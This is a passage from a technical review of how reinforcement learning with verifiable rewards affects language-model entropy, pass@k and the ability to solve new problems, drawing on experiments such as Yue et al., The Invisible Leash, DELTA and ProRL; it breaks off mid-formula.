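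Changing the training data gave a similar result. One model trained on all 17,000 problems, and another trained on 616 problems chosen from a few clusters of similar ones. The model with less varied data ended with about a fifth of the other's entropy (0.024 nats compared with 0.118), but its average accuracy in mathematics was slightly higher (45.1% compared with 44.1%).

Entropy is more informative about what a model can find in many attempts than about its average accuracy. Park and colleagues trained a model with each of 15 combinations of clipping limits. Models with higher entropy were more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts, but entropy had no clear relation to average accuracy. A developer who looks only at average accuracy could therefore miss a decline that matters for exploration.

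There is also direct evidence that some of the added certainty is unwarranted. Jin and colleagues found that before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave clearly higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its wrong ones. After GRPO, both were more probable and the gap between them had narrowed, which should not have happened if entropy fell only because training removed errors. The runs with the deepest entropy collapse also produced the most overconfident models.

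### Agents that act over many turns

The experiments above mostly use single responses to problems in mathematics and code. Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics and left open how well their entropy-control method would work for agents in changing environments. The derivation still applies to agents, because it concerns one next-token distribution at a time and does not depend on where the preceding text came from.

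Average token entropy is hard to interpret for language-model agents. Suppose an agent works for 20 turns of 500 tokens each, and its only uncertainty in each turn is a choice between two equally likely commands. Each choice has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but averaged over 500 tokens this is only 0.0014 nats, which looks like a complete collapse. Yet 20 such choices allow about a million different sequences of commands. Another agent might phrase its reasoning differently every time but always issue the same commands, so it would have high entropy without exploring at all.

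Counting an agent's actions avoids this problem because the counts don't depend on the wording around each action. In the bandit experiments, reinforcement learning led the small Gemma 2 model to try more arms, whereas Qwen2.5-7B abandoned the best arm in some games, which it had not done before training.

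## Does training on verifiable rewards narrow what a model can solve?

If training makes a model's responses more alike, the model may solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given many attempts. DeepSeek saw a sign of this while developing GRPO in 2024: training raised accuracy but not pass@k. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, says researchers still disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards teaches new skills.

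### How pass@k curves cross

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each in 2% of attempts. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 50.0% |
| 34 | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts. The trained model's success rate stays flat as attempts increase because extra attempts do not help on problems it never solves.

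The curves can cross even if the trained model can still produce the second solution. If training had reduced that solution's probability from 2% to 0.01%, the trained model's pass@256 would be 51.3% instead of 50%, and the curves would still cross.

### Base models catch up

The best-known evidence for such crossings comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained with RLVR with the models from which the training had started:

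| Area | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and, at each position, kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. For each math problem, they drew 128 to 1,024 responses.

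The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each was given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of 272 mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per question. On AIME 2024, trained models that started almost 30 points ahead also fell behind.

Yue and colleagues then ran their own training to see when the loss occurs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

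| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. The model kept improving on its training problems, but little of that improvement carried over to new ones.

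A comparison of six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave a milder result. On the new problems, the trained models reached a pass@256 of 67.0–69.7%, with three slightly above the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, all six scored higher than the base model (96.4–97.4% compared with 96.2%). These figures do not fit the paper's broader statement that base models score higher on every benchmark at large k. However, the GRPO figures are from step 150, before most of the drop in the longer run.

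*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also reports mixed results. Ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 for some combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it for others, and the average was slightly below the base models' average.

Most of these models are small by current standards. In a later conference talk, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a much stronger reasoning model from mid-2025. They also stated their conclusion more cautiously in the talk, saying that RLVR "rarely" expands what a model can solve and that the limit applies to current open-source methods.

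### Did the base model already have the solutions?

Pass@k can fall even if a trained model solves many new problems, as long as it loses slightly more than it gains. Yue and colleagues therefore compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not.

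They also tested whether the base model would be likely to write the trained model's responses. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the text's tokens).

For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues drew 16 responses each from the base model and the trained model, then calculated their perplexity under the base model. Lower perplexity means that the base model assigns the tokens higher probability on average. The trained model's responses mostly fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resembled text that the base model tends to write.

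But an average over tokens can hide one decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.1%. Compared with a token the model was certain of, that token makes the whole solution a thousand times rarer but raises its perplexity by only 0.7%. The test therefore shows that training kept the base model's general way of writing, but gives little evidence of whether training made a rare step common. Two problems are also too few to support the paper's claim that all the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

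### Restoring the entropy

Entropy collapse could explain the narrowing, because a model whose responses are nearly identical gains little from repeated attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On AMC 2023, for example, a temperature of 0.9 raised the trained model's entropy from 0.22 to 0.47 nats. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

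Lost entropy therefore explains only part of the gap. Raising the temperature does not restore the particular probabilities that training removed, and it may only make the model word the same method differently, as in the programming experiments described earlier.

Two other changes did not close the gap. Training with 32 responses per problem instead of 8 raised pass@k a little. A penalty for drifting from the base model, which might be expected to protect that model's variety, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

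### Counting problems gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared models problem by problem, using many more attempts. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 responses per mathematics problem for most models, and usually 1,024 or 2,048 on other tasks, including code, science and factual questions. A problem counts as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did.

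| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, including the two ProRL models, which had unusually long training runs designed to sustain exploration. Chance alone produces some gains and losses. If two models both solve a problem in 0.1% of attempts, there is a 46% chance that only one of them solves it within 1,024 attempts. But chance should produce gains and losses equally often, so it can't explain 175 losses against 48 gains, though it could easily explain 23 against 16.

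The totals also make gains look rarer than they are, because the starting models had already solved most of the problems and had few left to gain. The second ProRL model gained 5.7% of the 841 problems its starting model had failed to solve and lost 6.8% of the 2,563 the starting model had solved. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 3.5% of the problems its starting model had failed to solve and lost 0.9% of the others. Training shrank the set of solvable problems in both cases, even though Phi-4-reasoning-plus was more likely to gain an unsolved problem than to lose a solved one.

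The effect of training varies by task. On a task that involves counting the legs of a list of animals, ProRL solved 28% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL improved only to 30%, while the starting model reached 40%. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training on that task greatly reduced the number of attempts needed without narrowing what the model could solve.

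Wu and colleagues also followed one training run over 300 steps. After 30 steps, the model had gained 13 OlympiadBench problems and lost 22. By the end, the gains had shrunk to 5, the losses had grown to 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%.

Token entropy can miss this kind of narrowing. Across 32 responses per question, ProRL's wording became more varied after training (average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats), but its final answers became more alike (their entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66). Some of this convergence in answers is desirable, because average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% and most of these questions have a single right answer.

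### Why training loses solutions

Part of the reason is that training continues on problems the model can already solve. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, the measure of this is how much pass@k rises when the success rate p on a problem rises slightly:

change in pass@k ≈ k · (1 − p)^(k−1) · change in p.

If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, a small increase in p raises pass@256 by about 198 times that amount when p is 0.1%, about 20 times when p is 1%, and practically zero when p is 12.5%. So once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, further training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256. But the update still changes weights that the model uses for other problems and other methods, so it can make the model less likely to solve those problems or use those methods successfully.

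Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 problems, with eight responses per problem. The share of problems with at least seven of the eight responses correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between the fifth and the last pass, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They conclude that most updates in ordinary training cannot expand what the model can solve. This is a little too strong, because one success in eight responses does not show that the true success rate is 12.5%. A model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem will occasionally solve it in a group of eight responses. Training on that problem would be valuable, because the model's pass@256 on it is only 23%. Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty when they calculate which problems need more training. They also point out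 that a model can improve on individual problems even when the total falls.

Yue and colleagues suggest that the pretrained prior itself contributes, because it keeps nearly all samples close to what the base model already writes. Training therefore rarely has a successful new method to reinforce, which explains why gains are rare. Losses need a further cause, such as the overtraining that Chen and colleagues describe.

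### Learning from another model's solutions

Distillation trains a model on responses written by a stronger model. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. Distillation doesn't require the model to find solutions by sampling, so it can teach solutions that the model would sample too rarely for GRPO to reinforce.

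The comparison is uneven because DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model and its responses contain knowledge the student may lack. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same dataset. They trained one version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. They trained the other with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, discards groups in which every response earns the same reward.

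| Test | Base model, pass@256 | Fine-tuning, pass@256 (gained / lost) | DAPO, pass@256 (gained / lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% (28 / 18) | 55.1% (12 / 34) |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% (49 / 25) | 72.9% (25 / 61) |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% (4 / 4) | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% (5 / 1) | 56.7% (2 / 0) |

On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with a single attempt, 40.8% compared with 36.0%. The experiment shows that this base model could have learned to solve a wider range of problems from the same dataset, so its size did not cause the narrowing. But worked solutions contain far more information than a reward for the final answer, and they exist only if someone has already solved the problems.

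### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a model can reach a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average. It would get 12% of the problems right with 128 attempts at each, and 64% with 1,024. With 8,192 attempts, even a model that guessed in only one response out of ten would get 56% right by luck. The starting model beat ProRL on AIME 2024 by 93.3% to 83.3% at that number of attempts, but this is weak evidence that it can solve more problems by reasoning.

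*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the pass@k formula but counts a response as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought are right.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO. An 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 checked each piece of reasoning three times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and in places overtook it. By CoT-Pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

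The printed examples show why the two measures differ. In one AIME problem about a rhombus, the base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and still reached the correct answer, 480. In another, it set up a calculation with the wrong numbers, did not carry it out, and stated the correct answer, 104, which it may have remembered from its training data. AIME 2025 avoids this risk of memorization because it appeared after the base model's training data ended, and the trained model's lead was especially large on that exam.

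However, the result does not hold on every benchmark. The trained model had little or no lead on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found correct solutions, and training did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training data were too different from Minerva, which contains many physics questions and free-form answers.

They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, even though the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose 30% of a model's responses reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time. The rest reason badly and reach it 20% of the time, so the average reward is 0.41. In a large group, the advantage averages +1.00 for responses with correct reasoning and −0.43 for the others, so correct reasoning becomes more common.

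The proof assumes that correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. It also concerns averages, and a response that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning still gets the same advantage, +1.20, as one that reaches it through sound reasoning. The proof is compatible with a fall in pass@k, because the trained model in the two-problem example could reason correctly far more often than its base model and still have lost the ability to solve the second problem.

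Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some of the reasoning by hand. They looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where lucky answers matter most:

| Test | Base model: problems with at least one sound solution | Trained model: problems with at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
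| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The base model's rare successes therefore usually included real solutions, although the sample of AIME problems is tiny. These checks also used a different trained model from the one Wen and colleagues tested.

Code provides stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on code as in mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL gained 10 problems and lost 21 on a 323-problem version of LiveCodeBench, with 2,048 attempts per problem. The two 7-billion-parameter models lost far fewer, 6 and 7, and gained 5 each. Guessing therefore can't explain every crossing, but it may explain much of the base model's apparent lead on AIME.

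The automatic judge is another source of doubt because it may have rejected some short but valid solutions from the base model. Its instructions counted missing steps as errors, and Wu and colleagues found that the base model's responses averaged 1,426 tokens, compared with 4,989 for the DAPO model. Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand and reported results under both lenient and strict voting rules, which reduces but does not remove this concern.

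Formatting can similarly distort the comparison. A base model may solve a problem but format the answer in a way that the checking program does not recognise. When Chen and colleagues accepted any boxed answer in a response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Some of the improvement in pass@1 after training therefore comes from presenting answers correctly. However, the looser rule also accepts a response that boxes several different answers if one of them is right.

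### What a failed search can prove

No finite number of attempts can show that a model is unable to solve a problem. If all n attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n,

with 95% confidence. That is 1.2% after 256 failures, 0.29% after 1,024 and 0.04% after 8,192. A problem that looks new after training may therefore be one that the base model would have solved with more attempts, and a lost problem may still be within the trained model's reach.

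Taking k to infinity does not settle the matter either, because softmax gives every token some probability. A model that samples without restrictions will therefore eventually write every possible response, including every correct solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that uniformly random tokens would do the same. In that sense no training can add a solution, and saying that the base model could already produce one is meaningless without saying how many attempts it would need. Samplers that cut off unlikely tokens, as in these experiments, can make some solutions impossible, but a different sampling setting would make them possible again.

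The useful question is how training changes the number of attempts a solution takes, and the k that matters depends on the use:

- **A person who asks once** needs a high pass@1, and ordinary RLVR clearly helps.
- **A system that takes the most common of many answers** needs the right answer to be more common than any wrong one, which pass@k does not measure.
- **A system with a reliable checker**, such as a set of tests or a proof checker, can use as many attempts as it can afford, so pass@256 or more may matter.
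- **A later run of reinforcement learning** with eight responses per problem and 20 passes over the data draws only 160 responses to each problem, so a solution with a success rate of 0.01% will usually never appear.

A developer with a reliable checker can also keep the base model. In the two-problem example, eight attempts with the trained model followed by 248 with the base model would solve 99.7% of the problems on average, slightly more than 256 attempts with the base model alone. Most successes on the first problem would come within the first two attempts. Using both models recovers the lost solution when the system is in use, but further training that starts from the trained model alone would still rarely sample it.

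## When does training let a model solve new problems?

When a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed to solve, training may have amplified a solution that the base model produced only rarely. It may also have taught the model to combine skills it already had. Or it may have led to a discovery, meaning a solution that the base model does not produce in any practical number of samples.

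Amplification and discovery differ in how often the base model finds the solution. Composition concerns what the solution is made of, so a result can be both a composition and a discovery. Whether a result counts as amplification or discovery also depends on the sampling budget. A solution with a probability of one in 10,000 per sample appears in about 10% of searches with 1,024 samples and 56% of searches with 8,192.

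### Training for longer

ProRL, the unusually long training run described earlier, is the best-known case for discovery through longer training. *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces this claim to tasks on which the base model did poorly, particularly two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

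Wu and colleagues' larger samples support a more modest reading. In them, the ProRL-trained model lost more solvable problems than it gained. On graph colouring, training made first-attempt success far more common, but the starting model also solved every problem when given enough attempts. That gain is very useful, but it is amplification. ProRL also combined longer training with measures to sustain exploration, so its results do not isolate the effect of the extra training steps.

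### Composing known skills

A model may know how to remove repeated letters from a word and how to reverse a word, but fail to do one after the other ("hello" to "helo" to "oleh"). Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25 such functions. They gave the functions meaningless names such as "func_16" so the model could not guess from their names what they did.

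The model first learned each function separately. Yuan and colleagues then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways, with a reward only for the correct final string. They tested the copies on functions that this second stage had left out:

| Second stage of training | One function | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90% | below 25% | near 0% |
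| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | – | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | – | 64% | 27% |

A model that applies one function correctly 90% of the time should manage two in a row 81% of the time and three 73% of the time. The first copy did far worse, so its difficulty was composing the functions. On three-function problems, more than half of its failures came from ignoring the composition altogether. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, that error disappeared, and the most common failure was a mistake in a single function.

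On hard problems, the trained model's lead over the starting model also grew with more attempts. On problems with five functions, the lead was 4 percentage points at one attempt and about 25 at 1,024. With one or two functions, it shrank as attempts increased, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues conclude that narrowing appears on tasks the base model already does well, where the model has little left to learn.

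The gain here came from training on composed problems with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. It did not require a dense reward or an unusually long run. But a reward given only for correct answers can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes gives, so the model must have solved some two-function problems before training made this common. Reinforcing those solutions then led the model to compose three or more functions.

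The skill also transferred to Countdown, the number game described earlier. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number problems. After it learned to compose string functions, it solved 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had learned to compose but lacked those basics failed completely.

### Does the training data need composed problems?

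Several other studies suggest that practising skills separately is not enough to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA*, a 2025 benchmark of mathematical skills, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning on both, but almost always failed when a problem required the two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills helps less with composed tasks.

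*Composition-RL* (2026) tests the idea on larger models by joining existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems when trained on two-part problems, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original ones. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are average success rates, so they show that the models became more reliable at composition, but they don't show that the models could never do it before.

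Code seems to be an exception. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using six separate skills such as gravity and moving boxes. They report 60–70% success on combinations of skills the model had not trained on, compared with almost none before training. They suggest that a program can combine skills by merging two modules, whereas mathematics often requires a new line of reasoning. The trained model still failed when a problem called for a different kind of solution, such as recognising a perfectly periodic path.

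Training on composed problems does not always help, either. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the model had earlier imitated some two-part examples, and not at all if it had seen only the separate parts. This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' results, but the difficulty of the training problems may explain why. Yuan and colleagues used two-part problems, which the model could sometimes solve by itself. A model that has never combined the parts may almost never complete a three-part chain, so it would have almost no successes to learn from.

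Ma and Anand, in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, go further and credit imitation for the whole ability. Their models wrote programs from 119 basic operations on coloured grids. A handful of worked examples without shortcuts taught composition, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions. Yuan and colleagues' models did improve on compositions deeper than any they had trained on, so this limit does not hold for every task.

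Some compositions are also harder to learn than others of the same size. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the shapes of the expressions models wrote in Countdown. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)). This may be because a model that writes from left to right must write the first number before it has worked out the rest.

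### From zero successes to all of them

The strongest case for discovery comes from DELTA, a set of programming tasks by Sun and colleagues. One task family adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a new programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so the pretraining data could not have contained solutions. In the family they studied most closely, the program must accept every robot whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green-green-red-blue-blue.

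Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 other problems from the same family, it solved all 100 test problems. If the test problems were equally hard, the 12,800 failures would put the model's original success rate per attempt below about one in 4,000, with 95% confidence.

Ordinary GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress, because every program in every group failed. Sun and colleagues therefore began with a dense reward, the share of test cases a program passed. This reward alone stopped helping after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

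The model may have had successes to learn from during the long plateau. Each step used a group of 16 responses for each of 48 problems. At a success rate of 0.1%, 450 steps would contain about 340 groups with at least one correct program. In the chest game described earlier, training had an even chance of taking off with 35 groups that contained a success, but that threshold may not apply to a different model and task.

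The dense reward made the discovery possible, and continued training turned rare successes into a reliable skill. A curriculum could replace the dense reward, but only if its problems resembled the target. Practice on matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery, while equally difficult practice on reading colours as binary numbers did not. Reusing earlier successful answers made performance rise sooner but slowed later improvement. On a harder family of puzzles, even training with the dense reward produced no fully correct programs.

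### Learning to take shortcuts

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give an example of discovery without a dense reward. They pretrained a small model on a game that replaces strings of letters with single letters. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". The pretraining data contained only these single steps. The model then had to reduce long strings to one letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems in the usual step-by-step way.

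At each of the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model tried 16 problems 1,024 times each and solved none. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several steps into one, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered the single steps.

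Training included only the three easier levels, with 60% of problems from the easiest. Easier problems thus supplied the first successes, and a long run gave the shortcuts time to spread. The game also shows why imitation can do worse than reinforcement learning. Suppose n of G responses to a problem succeed, and a particular shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successful responses and k⁻ of the failed ones. Whether GRPO makes the shortcut more or less common depends on the sign of

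k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

If two of eight responses succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and five failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so GRPO makes the shortcut rarer. Imitation ignores the failures and copies both successful responses whole, including the one with the shortcut. In the experiment, imitation improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts.

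These discoveries are also compositions of known steps. The token limit creates much of the difficulty, since the pretrained model might have solved the same problems step by step with more tokens. In a test on simplifying logic circuits, Abdulsalam and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B could also learn short solutions that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts.

### How much the pretraining data must contain

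In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled both the pretraining data and the problems used for reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every reasoning step was correct, which rules out lucky guesses.

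On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the pretraining range. Ordinary mathematics tests may therefore show narrowing because pretraining already covers them well, while unfamiliar tasks leave more room for improvement.

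In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of every length in one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo, but only on two-operation problems in another kind. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the skill of solving longer problems did not transfer to it, even after reinforcement learning on both kinds. At 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the second kind. That 1% was about 100 million tokens, so it still contained many examples.

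Additional next-token training also helped. Zhang and colleagues spent part of a fixed computing budget on it, using problems at the edge of the model's ability, before starting reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, this did 10.8% better than spending the whole budget on reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement that might be credited to exploration therefore came from training on additional tokens of suitable data.

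### Exceptions to the narrowing

Newer experiments include several cases in which pass@k did not fall at large k. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026), in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, trained two sizes of Qwen3 with DAPO and tested them on 120 competition problems:

| Model | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@256, before → after |
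|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.080 → 0.104 | 0.512 → 0.483 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.144 → 0.229 | 0.633 → 0.642 |

The smaller model shows the usual crossing, while the larger one stays slightly ahead at 256 attempts. But the difference is only three or four problems for the smaller model and one for the larger.

Response length also distorts the comparison. Both models had to finish within 4,096 tokens. The larger model exceeded this limit in 21.6% of its responses before training and 1.2% afterwards. Some of its failures before training were therefore unfinished answers, so the result is weak evidence that training taught it new solutions. With a longer limit, the larger model might show the same narrowing as the smaller one, but Dilkes and colleagues did not test this.

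The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. When Bansal and colleagues applied it directly to checkpoints saved during pretraining, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school mathematics. When they first trained a checkpoint to imitate worked solutions, that training raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that imitation had already taught the model the solutions, so reinforcement learning could only refine them.

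This may explain some of the narrowing in models that developers fine-tune before reinforcement learning. It cannot explain all of it, because Yue and colleagues also found narrowing in Qwen2.5-7B without a separate imitation stage. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows that early reinforcement learning can widen what a weak model solves in a few dozen attempts. It does not rule out a crossing with more attempts, because they stopped at 32 and some of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found appeared only after hundreds.

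### Better results from a coin flip

Pass@k can rise even when the model has learned nothing from the reward. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict what a simulated environment would show after an action. They then tested it as an agent on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulator, with a list of the available actions in the prompt.

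| Reward during training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Actions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
| Similarity to the true next observation | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19.4% |
| Similarity to an unrelated observation | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Coin flip | 30.4% | 87.2% | 19.5% |

Coin-flip training raised pass@64 by 31 percentage points, even though a coin flip carries no information about the environment. The untrained model spent nearly two-thirds of its steps on actions that the simulator could not carry out, and about a quarter on repeating earlier cycles of actions. After coin-flip training, it repeated such cycles in 2% of steps. It also compared alternative actions more often in its written reasoning. Fixing these habits would let the model solve more tasks even if it had learned nothing new about the household.

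The experiment does not show what changed the habits. Random rewards favour no response on average, and the clipping effects described earlier should not have mattered because the training made only one update per batch. Che and colleagues also tried shuffling the similarity rewards among responses to the same prompt. Pass@64 was 71.5% or 75.6%, depending on which reward they shuffled, well above the untrained model but below the coin-flip result. The size of the gain therefore depends on training details that have little to do with useful information.

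The ALFWorld result shows that findings about narrowing from single answers in mathematics may not carry over to agents. An agent can fail repeatedly because it writes invalid commands or repeats the same actions, and training can raise its pass@k by removing those failures. Showing that such an agent has discovered a strategy would require comparing it with a base model that already acts competently.

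## Which changes to training preserve exploration?

Ordinary RLVR usually raises pass@1 but often lowers pass@k at large k. Researchers have tried to prevent that loss by changing the updates to individual tokens, rewarding responses that differ from one another, and changing the text the model continues. Pass@1 and pass@k are better tests of these changes than entropy, which can stay high when only the wording varies.

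### Keeping token probabilities spread out

An entropy bonus adds α · H to the training objective, where H is policy entropy and α sets the bonus's strength. Cui and colleagues found no value of α that worked well. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus hardly affected entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A penalty for drifting from the base model also kept entropy steady but lowered accuracy. Jin and colleagues used a conditional bonus, which avoided the explosion but raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

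*DAPO* (2025) changes the clipping rule instead. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one and A is its advantage, the token contributes

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A)

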